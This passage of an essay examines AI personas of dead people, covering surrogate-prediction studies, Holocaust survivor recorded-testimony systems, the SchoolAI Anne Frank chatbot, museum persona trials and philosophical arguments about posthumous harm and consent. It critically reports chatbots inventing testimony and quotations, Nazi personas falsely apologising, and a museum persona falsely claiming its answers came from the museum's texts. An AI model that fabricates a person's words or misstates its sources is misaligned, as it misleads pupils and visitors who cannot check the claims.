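Anachronism is easier to define. *CHARM* (2026), a benchmark, pairs historical characters with modern concepts they could not have known about. It scores separately whether a model recognises this limit when asked directly and whether its replies stay within it. A persona of Marie Curie might deny having heard of the internet and then, a few replies later, use an idea from the 1990s. For someone who died recently, the limit is the date of death, and the model's training data often runs past it. Some makers will deliberately cross that limit so that a generative ghost can comment on later events.

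Invented facts are hardest to catch when they are plausible. In one run of the simulation described in *Deterministic Narrative Gravity* (2026), which is set in the late Iron Age, a character mentioned the Atuatuci, a real tribe that Caesar wrote about but that was missing from the material the researchers had supplied. The researchers once called such additions "coherent hallucination" and now prefer "anachronism-free diegetic amplification", but they insist that a plausible addition is not evidence, whatever its name. A historian can look up a tribe, but most people's families don't appear in histories, so an invented cousin may go unnoticed once the relatives who would know have died.

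### Can a good average justify one sentence?

Suppose a method matches living people's answers 70% of the time, and a persona made with it generates "I forgive him." The 70% cannot be used as the probability that the dead person would have said so, because it is an average over hundreds of questions, many of them easy, and accuracy varies greatly between topics. In one of Ahn and colleagues' datasets, the model recovered 13.4 percentage points of question-specific variation on questions about public policy and only 0.4 points on the rest. Researchers cannot directly test how reliable a method is on forgiving one's killer, because people who have been killed cannot answer. The closest group they could ask is survivors of attempted murder, but some of them may be forgiving because they survived.

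Even a sound probability wouldn't justify having an avatar state a person's wishes in the first person. Shalowitz and colleagues cite a survey in which 75% of 1,311 American adults said they would not want to be kept alive in a coma with no chance of recovery. A persona that always refused life support would be right about three people in four without containing any information about them, and it would wrongly refuse on behalf of the fourth. An accurate prediction would be "three in four people would refuse", which an avatar speaking as the dead person can't express.

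A family might reply that they lived with the man, unlike strangers working from averages, and that the law already lets relatives speak for people who cannot. When a patient is incapacitated and has left no instructions, most US states tell doctors to ask a surrogate, usually a close relative, who must try to choose what the patient would have chosen. Researchers have tested how well surrogates do this.

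*How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2007) summarises 16 studies in which patients said what treatment they would want in imagined emergencies and their surrogates guessed separately. Across 2,595 pairs, the surrogates were right about 68% of the time. They did no better if the patient had chosen them or discussed treatment with them. The paper also tests a crude rule based on what Americans generally want. The rule assumes that everyone wants life-saving treatment if there is at least a 1% chance of recovering the ability to reason, remember and communicate, and that otherwise nobody does. In the scenarios that allowed a comparison, the rule was right 78.5% of the time and the surrogates 78.4%, so knowing the patient personally gave no measurable advantage.

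Raw percentages can overstate how accurately relatives predict a patient's choices, just as they can for digital twins. *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* tested 200 patient-surrogate pairs on stroke treatment. When the choice was between a clot-dissolving drug and nothing, surrogates predicted the patient's choice correctly 96% of the time. But 97.5% of patients and 97.5% of surrogates chose the drug, so people paired at random would have agreed about 95.1% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by dividing the agreement beyond chance by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. Here it is (0.96 − 0.951) / (1 − 0.951), or about 0.18, where 1 is perfect agreement. In another scenario, kappa was slightly below zero.

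Relatives also tend to overrate how well they know a person's wishes. In *I Wish I Knew*, Meier, Wieczorek and colleagues (2025) asked 667 older people in Switzerland about their partners' wishes for the end of life. More than 80% thought they knew these wishes rather well or very well, but their answers were correct between 35% and 81% of the time, depending on the question. On average, they gave the partner's exact answer for 5.1 of 11 preferences and got the general direction right for 8.6. More confident people were somewhat more accurate. Earlier research they discuss found that people making decisions for a patient often project their own preferences onto the patient.

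Some of the evidence is more encouraging. *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia*, a review, found a median agreement of 71% between surrogates and patients, and in one of its studies, discussing preferences beforehand was associated with a large gain in accuracy. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* describes surrogates as no better than chance, which fits the worst stroke scenarios but overstates the general finding. It also reports that about 30% of patients change their own minds unpredictably, which accounts for part of the surrogates' error.

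Medical choices may also be an unfair test of how well relatives know someone. A woman who has never discussed ventilators with her brother may know very well whether he held grudges. These studies did not ask about grudges, so relatives can still argue that they knew his character, but their account of it would only be their opinion. Doctors consult surrogates because someone has to decide about the ventilator quickly, and a surrogate who is right two times in three may be the best person available. There is no similar need to decide what a dead man would say to his killer. The research supports letting relatives give their view under their own names, with its likely error in mind, but not presenting that view as the dead person's own statement.

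Earp and colleagues' defence of prediction depends on the same necessity. They report that an early prototype of a personalised predictor was 70.6% accurate, about the same as typical estimates for human surrogates. That could help a frightened family in an intensive care unit, but it is a much weaker reason to let a persona speak in court, where silence is an acceptable alternative.

### What a fidelity standard could contain

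There appears to be no accepted standard for personas of the dead, but researchers in medicine and survey science have proposed most of what such a standard would need.

Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, rejects Earp and colleagues' proposal to predict a patient's treatment preferences with a model fine-tuned on the patient's messages. If the messages reveal a preference, people should read them. If they don't, the model fills the gap with patterns from other people, and its output still appears to be the patient's view. Fine-tuning also discards information about whether a remark was a joke, how old it is and who heard it. Marchegiani would instead have software find the relevant passages and show them word for word, with their date, context and source, sorted into those for and against a treatment. For a simulation of a dead person, this would mean that every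 statement attributed to the person comes with the passages that support it, or with the name of the living person who wrote it.

The dilemma is slightly oversimplified, because a record can support answers it doesn't state. Park and colleagues found that their interviews directly answered about one in ten survey questions and gave some basis for inferring the answers to about four in ten. For example, a full-time student probably has no workplace supervisor, even if the transcript never mentions supervisors. Such inferences are legitimate, and Marchegiani's method could accommodate them if the simulation's maker stated the premises.

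**Held-out tests.** Earp and colleagues want predictors tested on competent people and compared with human surrogates. Ahn and colleagues' results suggest also comparing a persona with the average answer, because a test that the persona cannot win against that average has not shown that it represents anyone in particular. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) recommends collecting human answers to the actual target questions whenever possible, since success on old questions does not prove success on new ones. Brunet's judges, who knew the person, are the natural test of manner. Given Leins and colleagues' results, the maker should also run that test late in a long conversation.

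A simulation could be barred from answering on topics the dead person's record does not cover. Marchegiani's argument points toward such a bar, and the Holocaust survivor interviews already work this way. A strict bar would make a generative persona somewhat dull. A granddaughter who asks a simulated grandmother what she thinks of the new baby is not misleading anyone, and may prefer an invented answer to a refusal. The bar makes more sense where a listener will act on the reply or cannot check it, as in a court or a classroom. Testers could use CHARM's distinction between recognising a limit and keeping to it to check whether a maker's bar works.

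Brunet argues that a good copy should match the range of things a person might have said, because people do not always respond in the same way. To show this uncertainty, a maker could generate a reply fifty times and report how often the persona forgave, but the error rate from tests on living people is a safer figure to display. The twins' answers vary less than people's do, so fifty identical replies might show only how uniform the model is.

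The source person could also check the persona before dying, though Christopher Pelkey had no chance to do so. *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* (Sim, Quek and colleagues, 2025), a study of planning for future medical care, had 15 participants train an AI agent to represent their wishes and found 86.7% agreement with it. Ethicists whom Earp and colleagues discuss suggest that a model could draft a person's advance instructions for the person to correct and approve. An approved answer is the person's own dated statement, so it needs no prediction. But 15 people is a tiny sample, and agreeing with a plausible draft is easier than writing one's own answer.

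## Historical figures and Holocaust survivors in teaching

Teachers can let a class question a dead person through recorded answers or a chatbot. A recorded-answer system such as Dimensions in Testimony plays only what the person said in the interview, whereas a chatbot playing a historical figure can answer any question. The two differ most when a pupil asks something the person left no answer to.

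### Seven days of questions for Pinchas Gutter

The USC Shoah Foundation and its technical partners developed their method with Pinchas Gutter, a survivor born in Łódź, Poland. *How Many Utterances Are Needed to Support Time-Offset Interaction?* (Artstein, Leuski and colleagues, 2015) describes how they chose the questions. Museum educators and other experts listed the 99 most common ones, and the audience at an event in New Jersey, mostly students, wrote 746 more on cards. Gutter then answered questions for five days in March 2014. Stephen Smith, the Foundation's director at the time, asked most of them. Because Gutter knew him well and might leave things unexplained, strangers and children asked the questions in some sessions. The team cut the footage into 1,420 clips, some only one word long.

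Next, about 120 people talked to the recorded Gutter while hidden operators picked the clips by hand. The clips directly answered at least 58% of what people said. Gutter returned for two days in August and recorded 597 more clips to fill the gaps, which raised the coverage of new questions to the 95% already mentioned.

The team had not recorded a direct answer even to "Where do you live now?", which four people asked in exactly those words. Visitors also asked much more than expected about Gutter's work, his children and his present life. He was still alive and could supply those answers, though they were only true as of 2014.

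Later interviews followed a similar plan. Boghani (2019), in *How Technology Helps Preserve the Testimony of Holocaust Survivors*, reported that more than 50 cameras filmed each person giving 16 to 20 hours of testimony over five days. The March of the Living Digital Archive Project's *Dimensions in Testimony* gives a total of 66 interviews, and the USC Shoah Foundation has said it has no capacity to record more.

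Recording the answers was hard on the survivors. Sam Harris had to change his T-shirt at every hourly break because he imagined himself back at the scene to answer each question (Gamber, 2025, *Human Interactions With Holocaust Survivor AIs*). He said he did it so that people could look him in the face and ask him a question a hundred years from now. Aaron Elster, who survived as a child in hiding, died in 2018, but visitors to the Illinois Holocaust Museum could still question his recording in September 2026 (CBS News, 2026, *Holocaust survivor Aaron Elster still telling his story in death*).

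### When no clip fits

The team had to record evasive replies for the program to play when no clip fit the question. It got some of these by asking Gutter a question and telling him not to answer it. Traum and colleagues had the program use training questions to choose its cut-off score, balancing wrong clips against unnecessary evasions.

Traum, Georgila and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating Spoken Dialogue Processing for Time-Offset Interaction*, found that an early automated version made errors on 10% to 16% of what users said. Staff at the Foundation read the logs and link badly answered questions to better clips by hand, so the matching has probably improved since. Anyone can check a correction by watching the clip that the question now triggers.

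In *The virtual Holocaust survivor*, an article carried by the education programme March of the Living, a journalist asked David Traum, who led the language research, whether the responses are Gutter's or an AI's. "In a way it's both," he replied. The words are all Gutter's, but the software selects which of them answer the question. Smith preferred to call the system a voice-activated search engine. His description is better for teaching, because pupils already know that a search can return the wrong page.

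### Engagement, and what pupils learn

Makhortykh observes in *The Mnemonic Paradox* (2026) that more good information about the Holocaust and other genocides exists now than ever before. Institutions still have to get it to an audience, and a conversation may hold the attention of people who would not sit through an archive video. Gamber watched twenty visitors, one at a time, question the recording of Renée Firestone, a survivor of Auschwitz-Birkenau. They felt freer to ask sensitive questions than they probably would have with Firestone in the room.

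Because visitors choose the questions, they can miss important parts of a survivor's story. Gamber had to ask several questions about each member of Firestone's family to find out what had happened to them. A visitor who never asks about Firestone's sister Klara will not hear that the Nazis used Klara in medical experiments and then murdered her. In an ordinary interview, someone would have made sure that this story was told.

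Traum and colleagues report an early trial with school groups in Los Angeles and Illinois. Some students questioned a living survivor, and others questioned the recorded Gutter through a museum guide, who relayed their questions to the system. The table shows the share who agreed with each statement.

| Statement | Living survivor (28 students) | Recording (25 students) |
|---|---|---|
| I could connect with the survivor's story | 57% | 72% |
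| The activity kept my attention | 100% | 80% |
| It will have a positive impact on me | 86% | 92% |

With groups this small, two of the three gaps could easily be due to chance. The gap in attention, which favours the living survivor, is less likely to be. The survivors were also different people with different stories, which could also have contributed to the gaps. One student said they asked the system less specific questions because it sometimes answered a different question from the one asked. All three statements were about how the students felt, so they don't show what the students knew afterwards.

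There are few controlled studies of learning. Two recent ones are the experiments with deepfakes of Einstein and Curie described earlier. One found that readers remembered more than viewers, but participants in both experiments could not ask the deepfakes questions.

The most useful comparison in schools did not involve AI. In *Learning Historical Thinking With Oral History Interviews*, Bertram, Wagner and Trautwein (2017) randomly assigned 35 ninth-grade classes in Germany, with about 900 pupils, to meet a witness to historical events, watch the witness on video, read a transcript, or have none of these lessons. Pupils who met the witness were more enthusiastic and thought they had learned more, but they did worse on the tests than pupils who used video or text. Pupils' enthusiasm for a simulated witness is therefore weak evidence that they are learning history from it. The result is also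 mildly reassuring for when no survivors are left to visit schools.

Good trials are rare partly because teachers teach whole classes. If 20% of the variation in test scores lies between classes, a study that assigns classes of 25 needs 1 + 24 × 0.2 = 5.8 times as many pupils as one that assigns pupils individually. Detecting an effect of 0.3 standard deviations would then take about 1,000 pupils, or 41 classes, in each group, based on the rule of thumb that a study assigning people individually needs 16/d² people per group to detect an effect of d standard deviations. Testing pupils beforehand would reduce that number, but few makers of classroom chatbots are likely to pay for such a trial.

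### The Anne Frank chatbot

SchoolAI, a Utah company, provides chatbots that teachers can set up and monitor. One of its ready-made chatbots spoke as Anne Frank, the Jewish girl who kept a diary while hiding from the Nazis in Amsterdam. In January 2025 complaints about it spread on social media. Wilkins reports in *Schools Using AI Emulation of Anne Frank* that the Berlin historian Henrik Schönemann tried the chatbot and found that it avoided blaming the Nazis for Frank's death. "Instead of focusing on blame," one reply began, before turning to tolerance and the lessons of the past. Schönemann called it a kind of grave-robbing and wrote that it "violates every premise of Holocaust-education."

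SchoolAI responded within days in *Strengthening ethical AI in classrooms* (2025). Its staff had instructed the model to keep replies short, stay in character and stick to the theme of the lesson. When a pupil asked "Who killed you?", the chatbot replied that Anne had died of illness in a concentration camp and suggested focusing on a better future. The statement about illness is true, since she probably died of typhus, and an automatic fact-check would have passed it, but the reply did not say who was responsible for her death.

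SchoolAI then instructed its historical chatbots to answer hard questions directly and to add notes from outside the character. The new reply gives the place and date of Anne Frank's death and mentions her more than two years in hiding. A bracketed note names the Nazi regime. The chatbot then resumes in character: "Despite the tragedy, I believed in the goodness of people."

This is a clear improvement, but the last sentence is still invented testimony. Anne wrote her famous line about people being good at heart in July 1944, about three weeks before her arrest. Nobody knows whether she still believed it in Bergen-Belsen. By adding "despite the tragedy", the model presented a hope she had in hiding as her view of her own murder. The accurate part of the reply is the note, which is not written in her voice.

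SchoolAI defended role-play as an engaging classroom activity. Teachers had told the company that students loved the historical chatbots and that the replies were mostly accurate, though some wanted more detail and direct citations. The company also said that teachers choose the activity, can follow every conversation on a live dashboard, and make sure students know it is a role-play. A dashboard can help a teacher catch abuse or distress, but one person watching thirty conversations will easily miss a chatbot's omissions. SchoolAI kept the feature running while promising content warnings, links to reputable sources, and an advisory board whose first task would be to form a view on role-play.

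The design that Marchegiani proposed for patients' messages would suit the diary, with a program showing pupils the relevant entries and their dates. The program would find no entry that answers "Who killed you?", so pupils would need a historian's account for that question.

### Invented testimony

Chatbots have also made Holocaust perpetrators seem better than they were. The Forward's *Artificial intelligence chat app lets you talk to virtual high-ranking Nazis* describes an app with about 20,000 simulated historical figures, in which simulations of Nazis who never repented apologised for the Holocaust. *AI and the Holocaust: Rewriting History?*, a 2024 report by UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education and culture, criticised the same app and said it had claimed that Joseph Goebbels, Hitler's propaganda minister, tried to prevent violence against Jews. Developers train language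 models to be agreeable, which makes them poorly suited to simulating Goebbels. A pupil who hears him apologise could conclude that the organisers of the genocide came to regret it.

UNESCO also warned that AI could invent events and witnesses. ChatGPT had described a campaign of mass drownings that never took place, and Google's chatbot had made up quotations from witnesses. Similar errors reach children through social media. Berendsen's *How TikTok Is Distorting the Memory of the Holocaust* describes an AI Anne Frank that says the Nazis murdered her in Auschwitz, although the real Anne Frank died in Bergen-Belsen.

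An error like this can help Holocaust deniers, who only have to create doubt. If a museum's simulated survivor "remembers" a camp that the real one never saw, a denier can show the clip and claim that museums fabricate testimony, then say the same of genuine recordings. Committed deniers will claim this anyway, but a museum that has never generated a survivor's words can answer them with the original footage. The designers of the Gutter system gave up some realism to protect that answer. Instead of using animation to hide the joins between clips, they chose a visible dissolve, so every frame comes from the interview and viewers can tell where each answer ends.

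Kozlovski and Makhortykh (2025), in *Digital Dybbuks and Virtual Golems*, consider whether a generative survivor could ever be acceptable. They imagine one with a synthetic voice and face that can answer questions the survivor never addressed. It could bring survivors who left only written or audio interviews to a wider audience, leave out graphic detail for young children, and draw attention to people whose stories museums seldom use. They assess it with a test from the philosophers John Danaher and Sven Nyholm, under which a digital duplicate of a person is permissible if five conditions hold:

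- The person gave informed consent.
- The duplicate does at least a little good.
- People who deal with it know what it is.
- Its makers have reduced the risks.
- The situation does not require the real person.

Kozlovski and Makhortykh think a little good is not enough when the memory of a genocide is at stake, and they would require the benefits to outweigh the risks. On the last condition, they argue that the debate is becoming theoretical, since soon no survivor will be alive to visit a class. That argument supports recordings much better than generated speech, because the recordings will still exist and a model's output will still not be testimony.

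Their main example is Eva Kor, who was ten when the Nazis began using her and her twin sister in medical experiments at Auschwitz. In 1995 she publicly forgave the Nazis in her own name, a decision that other survivors have disputed. A generative version of Kor that focused on anger would misrepresent her, and one that talked only of forgiveness would oversimplify her. If a pupil asked about the genocide in Rwanda, the model might extend her forgiveness to people she never mentioned, whereas her real recording would play one of its fallback clips.

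They suggest that a duplicate could say "I" only when quoting Kor and put a disclaimer before any other statement, or could refer to Kor as "she" throughout. They worry that the third person would make the experience less immersive. That seems a minor loss in a history lesson, and the third person would let pupils ask about Rwanda without anyone inventing Kor's opinion.

Ginsburg (2026) reports in *ChatGPT, baust du mir eine Holocaust-Überlebende?* that Germany's Social Democratic Party has produced an AI likeness of a woman whom the Nazis persecuted, and that others are planning avatars of witnesses. Ginsburg calls the practice a sacrilege.

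### Why museums tried fiction

The National Gallery of Denmark used retrieval to restrict its chatbot of the sculptor Anne Marie Carl-Nielsen to curated sources, so it could not answer most of the questions visitors might ask, such as what she loved or hated (Løvlie, 2026, *If These Walls Could Talk*). The gallery printed cards with questions it could answer, and Løvlie compares the result to browsing a list of frequently asked questions.

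Engstrøm and Løvlie (2025), in *Using a Large Language Model as Design Material*, tried looser restrictions at the Workers Museum in Copenhagen, where most visitors walked straight past a group of mannequins representing strikers of the late nineteenth century. Engstrøm gave ChatGPT the museum's texts and created three strikers, each of whom handled questions the texts did not answer differently. Lars had a stock reply that he knew nothing about that, Jørgen was to steer the conversation to something the texts covered, and Erik had no instruction. Eight people aged 12 to 28 and two museum educators spoke to the mannequins, while a researcher typed their questions and played the replies aloud.

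The testers asked 108 questions between them. Like the people who questioned Gutter's recording, they were curious about ordinary life, asking about the strikers' feelings, pets and favourite food. Lars could not answer such questions. Most testers preferred Erik, and so did the two educators, who had arrived worried about misinformation.

The researchers found no factual errors about history in the replies, but ten replies broke the instructions. In several sessions a persona falsely claimed that its information came from the museum's texts. Such claims are also factual errors, and visitors are unlikely to catch them. The lack of historical errors is encouraging but weak evidence of accuracy, because when a test finds no errors in n answers, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3/n, which here is nearly 3%. At that rate, a museum that handled 1,000 questions a day would give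 almost 30 wrong answers.

The designers could not hold the chatbot to its sources because an instruction in a prompt is only more text for the model to continue, which makes some replies more likely but rules none out. Newer models may follow instructions more reliably, but if the sources do not mention a striker's favourite dish, even a model that follows them perfectly can only decline to answer or make something up. Gutter's team could call him back to the studio to answer more questions, which is impossible with a man who went on strike in the 1870s.

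So Engstrøm and Løvlie gave the model Martin Andersen Nexø's novel *Pelle the Conqueror*, about a poor boy who moves from Sweden to Denmark, and had a new persona, Mads, answer as its hero. Another persona, Jens, relied on factual articles about the period. Three 14-year-old girls tested both and preferred personal stories to general description. Five of the 38 replies broke the instructions, and Jens invented children for himself. If Mads invents a pet, he misrepresents no real person. The worst error he can make is an anachronism, such as Løvlie's example of a poor Danish labourer who says he loves sushi.

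Løvlie's students went further at the National Museum of Denmark, creating a Viking sorceress who tells fortunes. Visitors choose a rune, hear a prophecy in verse and can take it home on a postcard. The prophecies are made up, but visitors are unlikely to mistake them for the museum's account of history. Løvlie would also like to see a striking worker and a factory owner argue their cases, so that visitors have to judge between them.

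Fiction protects visitors only if they notice it, and some of Løvlie's evidence suggests that they may not. The three girls could not clearly say how Mads's answers differed from Jens's. In an earlier project, image software labelled a picture of open-heart surgery as a guitar, and many visitors either missed such mistakes or began to doubt their own eyes. A museum should therefore tell visitors that the character comes from a novel and keep reading the conversations after opening day. In Hardaker (2026), *When Historical Figures Speak Again, Stewardship Cannot End at Launch*, Ailias AI, a company that makes historical personas, similarly calls for named stewards, continuing review by curators and openness about interpretive choices.

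### Agatha Christie's writing course

In 2025 the online teaching company BBC Maestro released a writing course under the name of Agatha Christie, who died in 1976. The course falls between the recorded interviews and the chatbots. Scholars assembled the script from her letters, interviews and other writings, the actor Vivien Keene performed it, and AI gave Keene the likeness of Christie. The company that manages Christie's works, run by her great-grandson James Prichard, took part, and the family insisted that the words be hers.

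The Christie course avoids the main fault of the Anne Frank chatbot because no language model composed its advice. It uses a scripted avatar, and the script is drawn from Christie's own writing. The course is still less her own work than Gutter's interview is his, because she did not choose the topics or their order, or know that she was teaching a course. If Christie had told a friend in 1931 that she never planned her chapters and an interviewer in 1955 that she always did, the scholars would have to choose one answer for a lesson on planning. They could keep this honest by giving students the source and date of every passage.

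The family's agreement is some protection against misuse, and relatives who know the archive may catch mistakes. But they also have a commercial interest in Christie's name, so their approval cannot replace the sources. The stakes are low in any case, because students can check the advice against her autobiography and dozens of novels, and a student who follows a misleading tip ends up with a weaker chapter. The likeness probably does more to sell the course than to teach writing, since a printed anthology of the same passages would contain all of her advice.

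## Whether the dead can be wronged, and whose permission counts

Agatha Christie's family agreed to the writing course, but nobody could ask Christie herself. The family's approval would be enough if the dead had no claims of their own. Philosophers have argued for decades about whether they do, mostly over wills, burials and slander, and their arguments apply to simulated personas too.

The case that a maker wrongs a dead person by simulating them without consent has four steps:

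1. People have interests in what happens after they die.
2. Putting words in a dead person's mouth sets some of those interests back.
3. The setback comes after the death, but it harms the person who once lived.
4. Harming someone in this way without their consent wrongs them.

Most of the philosophical dispute is about whether anyone is left to harm after death. For AI personas, it matters just as much whether attributing invented words to a person sets back their interests at all.

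### Harm that nobody feels

Joel Feinberg (1977), in *Harm and Self-Interest*, held that a person has an interest in something if they stand to gain or lose by how it turns out, and that to harm someone is to invade one of their interests. He imagined somebody spreading a vicious lie about him among people far away, and thought it would damage his interest in having a good name even if he never heard of it. He argued that since a living person can be harmed without knowing it, a dead person's ignorance does not rule out harm either.

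In his 1981 reply to Feinberg, Ernest Partridge agreed that the two cases must be judged the same way, but he drew the opposite conclusion. If the lie never affects the living man, it harms neither him nor the dead man, although telling it is wrong in both cases. Partridge suspected that people see harm to the living man only because they can't quite believe that the lie will never get back to him. That may explain some of the intuition. But Heathwood's *Posthumous Harm* (2026) discusses Thomas Nagel's example of a man whose friends betray him and ridicule him behind his back. Partridge has to say that this man suffers no harm as long as the betrayal never affects his life, which is hard to accept.

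His main objection is that the dead no longer exist, whereas the deceived man is only unaware. "Nothing happens to the dead," he wrote. Feinberg first answered that the interests themselves are harmed, and that some of them outlive their owner. Partridge replied that an interest has to be somebody's. Feinberg eventually gave up his answer because it made each interest sound like "a little person in its own right."

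George Pitcher offered a better answer in 1984, and Feinberg adopted much the same view. According to Pitcher, the victim is the person who was alive, not the corpse or a ghost. If a son breaks a promise to his dead mother, he wrongs the woman to whom he made it. *George Pitcher on the Misfortunes of the Dead* (Hauskeller, 2017) explains how Pitcher extended this view from wrongs to harms. The philosopher Bishop Berkeley had a son, William, who died at 14. Suppose William had an inherited condition that made an early death certain. Then Berkeley had the misfortune of having a son who would die young, whether or not he knew it, and this would have been true even if Berkeley had died first.

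### When the harm occurs

Suppose a woman decides at 40 that nobody should ever imitate her voice, and her son clones it after she dies at 80. Pitcher's answer seems to let the cloning change her past. On Feinberg's later view, though, she was harmed from the age of 40, when she formed a wish that was going to fail.

Heathwood defends this kind of claim with an example about smoking. Mia announces that she is having her last cigarette, but lights another five years later. The second cigarette makes it true that the first was not her last, without causing anything in the past. Cloning the voice likewise makes it true that the woman's wish was one that would fail.

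Joan Callahan objected in 1987 that if the harm belongs to a time before the act, the wrongdoer would be to blame before doing anything. This objection seems answerable, because the son can become blameworthy when he clones the voice, even if the harm came earlier.

Hauskeller has two better objections. The first is that while the woman was alive, her son could still have chosen not to clone her voice, so it was not yet true that he would. Heathwood notes that a defender can accept this and say that her wish became frustrated only when he acted. The second is that a life would never be finished. An author's life would turn out worse if someone destroyed his masterpiece after his death, but good after all if a copy turned up 200 years later, until readers forgot him again. Defenders of posthumous harm can reply that few people care what happens in a thousand years, but the implication remains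 strange.

Another problem is whether old wishes still count. Heathwood borrows Richard Brandt's example of his six-year-old son, who wants to ride a roller coaster on his fiftieth birthday. Nobody thinks the son has to go at 50 if he no longer wants to. But if a wish stops mattering when its owner no longer has it, the wishes of the dead stop mattering too, since the dead no longer have any. One reply is that the son changed his mind and the dead did not. Heathwood doubts this, because we could surely also ignore the wish if a blow to the head had made the son lose it. Nobody has a fully satisfying answer, but the example at least suggests that a refusal or permission from early adulthood should count for less if the person later said something different.

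### Wronging without harming

Perhaps the dead can be wronged without being harmed. Hauskeller thinks that harming someone, like kicking them, requires them to be there, whereas wronging them, like remembering them, does not. *Speaking of the Dead*, by the philosopher Geoffrey Scarre, defends Pitcher's view of harm but reaches a similar conclusion about people who don't care about their reputation. A slander cannot harm such a person, but it may still wrong them, because it fails to treat them as a moral agent should be treated. In *Are There Duties To The Dead*, published in Philosophy Now, Walter Ott denies that we have any such duties. He also objects that if anything contrary to someone's interests harms them, a teacher harms a student by grading fairly. That is a good reason not to treat every harm as a wrong, but it does not show that the dead cannot be harmed or wronged.

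The distinction matters for personas because it is often unclear whether invented words set back a dead person's interests. Few people who died before the 2020s had any view on being simulated by AI, but they did have other relevant wishes, such as keeping a secret or not appearing to support a cause they opposed. A persona can frustrate or fulfil these wishes. If events after death can harm the person who lived, they can presumably benefit that person too. If Christopher Pelkey wanted people to see him as forgiving, his sister's video may have served his interests even though he never said the words.

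An argument from interests therefore supports different conclusions about different personas. Requiring consent for all of them depends on a further claim, that people have authority over what others say in their name. Someone who forges a friend's signature on a petition the friend supports advances the friend's cause but still wrongs the friend. Creating a persona that speaks in the first person is similar if its audience will take its words as the dead person's own.

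A private griefbot may not put words in the dead person's mouth if the mourner treats its replies as fiction. Hatherley, Schiller and colleagues (2026), in *Postmortem Avatars in Grief Therapy*, discuss the view that mourners play a game of make-believe with such chatbots, which act like improvising performers who have studied a character. But they admit that the make-believe is fragile. Although Christi Angel knew that the simulation of her late partner was an AI system, once she started chatting she felt she was talking to him. Make-believe also doesn't protect privacy, because the chatbot can still reveal what was in the letters used to create it.

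### Reasons that don't depend on the dead

Even someone who thinks the dead can't be wronged has reasons to restrict personas of them, the most obvious being that survivors can suffer. Spitale and Germani report that after the Chinese singer Qiao Renliang died, fans made an avatar of him. His parents were outraged and said that it "exposed scars." This reason no longer applies once nobody who knew the person is alive, and it is weak when the survivors make the persona themselves.

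The public also has an interest in a true record. Scarre describes the Richard III Society, which has campaigned since 1924 to restore the English king's reputation and had more than four thousand members when he wrote. Historians may doubt its conclusions, but it objects to what it sees as falsehoods, and people can care about those without believing that Richard minds. The same interest is a reason to object to simulations that use invented speech without disclosing it. It is no reason to reject an accurate simulation that the dead person would have hated, and it may even be a reason to publish their secrets.

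Living people also need to know how others will treat them after death. Partridge used the example of Alfred Nobel, who left his fortune to fund prizes because he could expect his successors to carry out his will. If survivors ignored such instructions once the person had died, people would stop leaving them. Similarly, a woman who expects her children to turn her letters into a chatbot may write less candidly or burn the letters. This is a good reason to honour clear instructions, but it does not settle what to do when there are none. A rule that allowed personas unless the person had objected would also let people know what to expect.

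De Baets (2023), in *Posthumous Dignity of Dead Persons*, proposes a duty to the dead that does not depend on harm. He thinks we cannot harm or benefit the dead, but that they are past human beings and have a dignity the living should respect. This captures what seems wrong about using a dead woman's face to sell noodles, even if she has no relatives. It is less helpful in a case like Pelkey's, because his sister could sincerely say she made the video out of respect.

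### Donor, recipient and user

Consent is more complicated for a persona than for a will because more people are involved. In *Griefbots, Deadbots, Postmortem Avatars* (2024), Tomasz Hollanek and Katarzyna Nowaczyk-Basińska distinguish between the data donor, whose messages and recordings go into the persona; the data recipient, who holds this material after the death; and the service interactant, who is meant to talk to the persona. They illustrate these roles with invented companies.

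In one story, Bianca uploads her late grandmother Laura's messages to an app. Laura is the donor, and Bianca is both recipient and interactant. The free version carries advertising, and while Bianca is cooking carbonara to Laura's recipe, the simulated Laura tells her to order it from a delivery service instead. Bianca feels she has disrespected her grandmother, and finds she can delete her account but not the chatbot. Laura needed a say because the company was using her voice and her relationship with Bianca to sell things.

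Bianca, as the recipient, has a separate claim because the archive also contains her own words and whatever Laura told her about other relatives. A cousin who uploaded the conversation without asking would expose Bianca as well as Laura.

Another story is about the users. Henry, who is dying, secretly builds a chatbot of himself for his adult children, Rebecca and Simon. Simon doesn't want it and gets a stream of reminders, including emails from the simulated Henry. Rebecca uses it until the conversations exhaust her, then asks the company to shut it down. The company refuses because Henry paid for twenty years in advance. Henry consented, but the arrangement still goes badly for his children. Hollanek and Nowaczyk-Basińska therefore propose mutual consent, under which both the person simulated and the person who will use the simulation must agree. They also want companies to provide a dignified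 way to retire a persona and to restrict these services to adults.

Their three roles do not cover everyone a persona may affect. Gabriel Horcasitas did not talk with the Pelkey avatar or supply any data for it, but it addressed him by name in a courtroom he could not leave.

### Who can give permission

The person being simulated is the best authority on whether to permit it, provided they understood what they were agreeing to. Kozlovski and Makhortykh ask whether people can revoke such consent, and whether they can give it at all, since most of us think nobody can validly consent to slavery. The comparison seems too strong for a recorded interview, where the person knows what they said. It is more convincing for a generative persona, because the person is agreeing to sentences nobody has seen. They also cannot withdraw consent after death, however badly the persona turns out. An advance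 permission should therefore name the audience and the purpose, set an end date, and give someone the power to switch the persona off.

Next of kin can supply knowledge of the person, though research on medical surrogates suggests that they overestimate how much they know and tend to project their own preferences. Kozlovski and Makhortykh raise the possibility that relatives could use a persona to promote a cause the dead person opposed. A widow can waive her own objection to a simulation of her husband, but this does not show that he would have agreed. If she has evidence of his wishes, such as a conversation with him about being simulated, that evidence should count, whoever reports it.

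An estate has even less authority of this kind. An executor can carry out written instructions, and in some places an estate has a statutory right to license a person's likeness. But that right is not evidence of what the person wanted, and it gives the estate a financial reason to agree to a simulation.

If the source person left no instructions, the strictest view is that nobody can consent for them. The philosophers Carl Öhman and Luciano Floridi would not allow companies to recreate someone's relatives or friends unless those people had consented themselves. Hollanek and Nowaczyk-Basińska call such a ban infeasible, partly because a company could hardly verify consent. They would have the app ask the user questions such as whether the person ever said how they wanted to be remembered. This is a sensible approach for private use like Bianca's. But a broadcaster or a court deals with few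 personas and can ask for proof of consent, so it can't use the difficulty of verification as an excuse.

### Presumed consent

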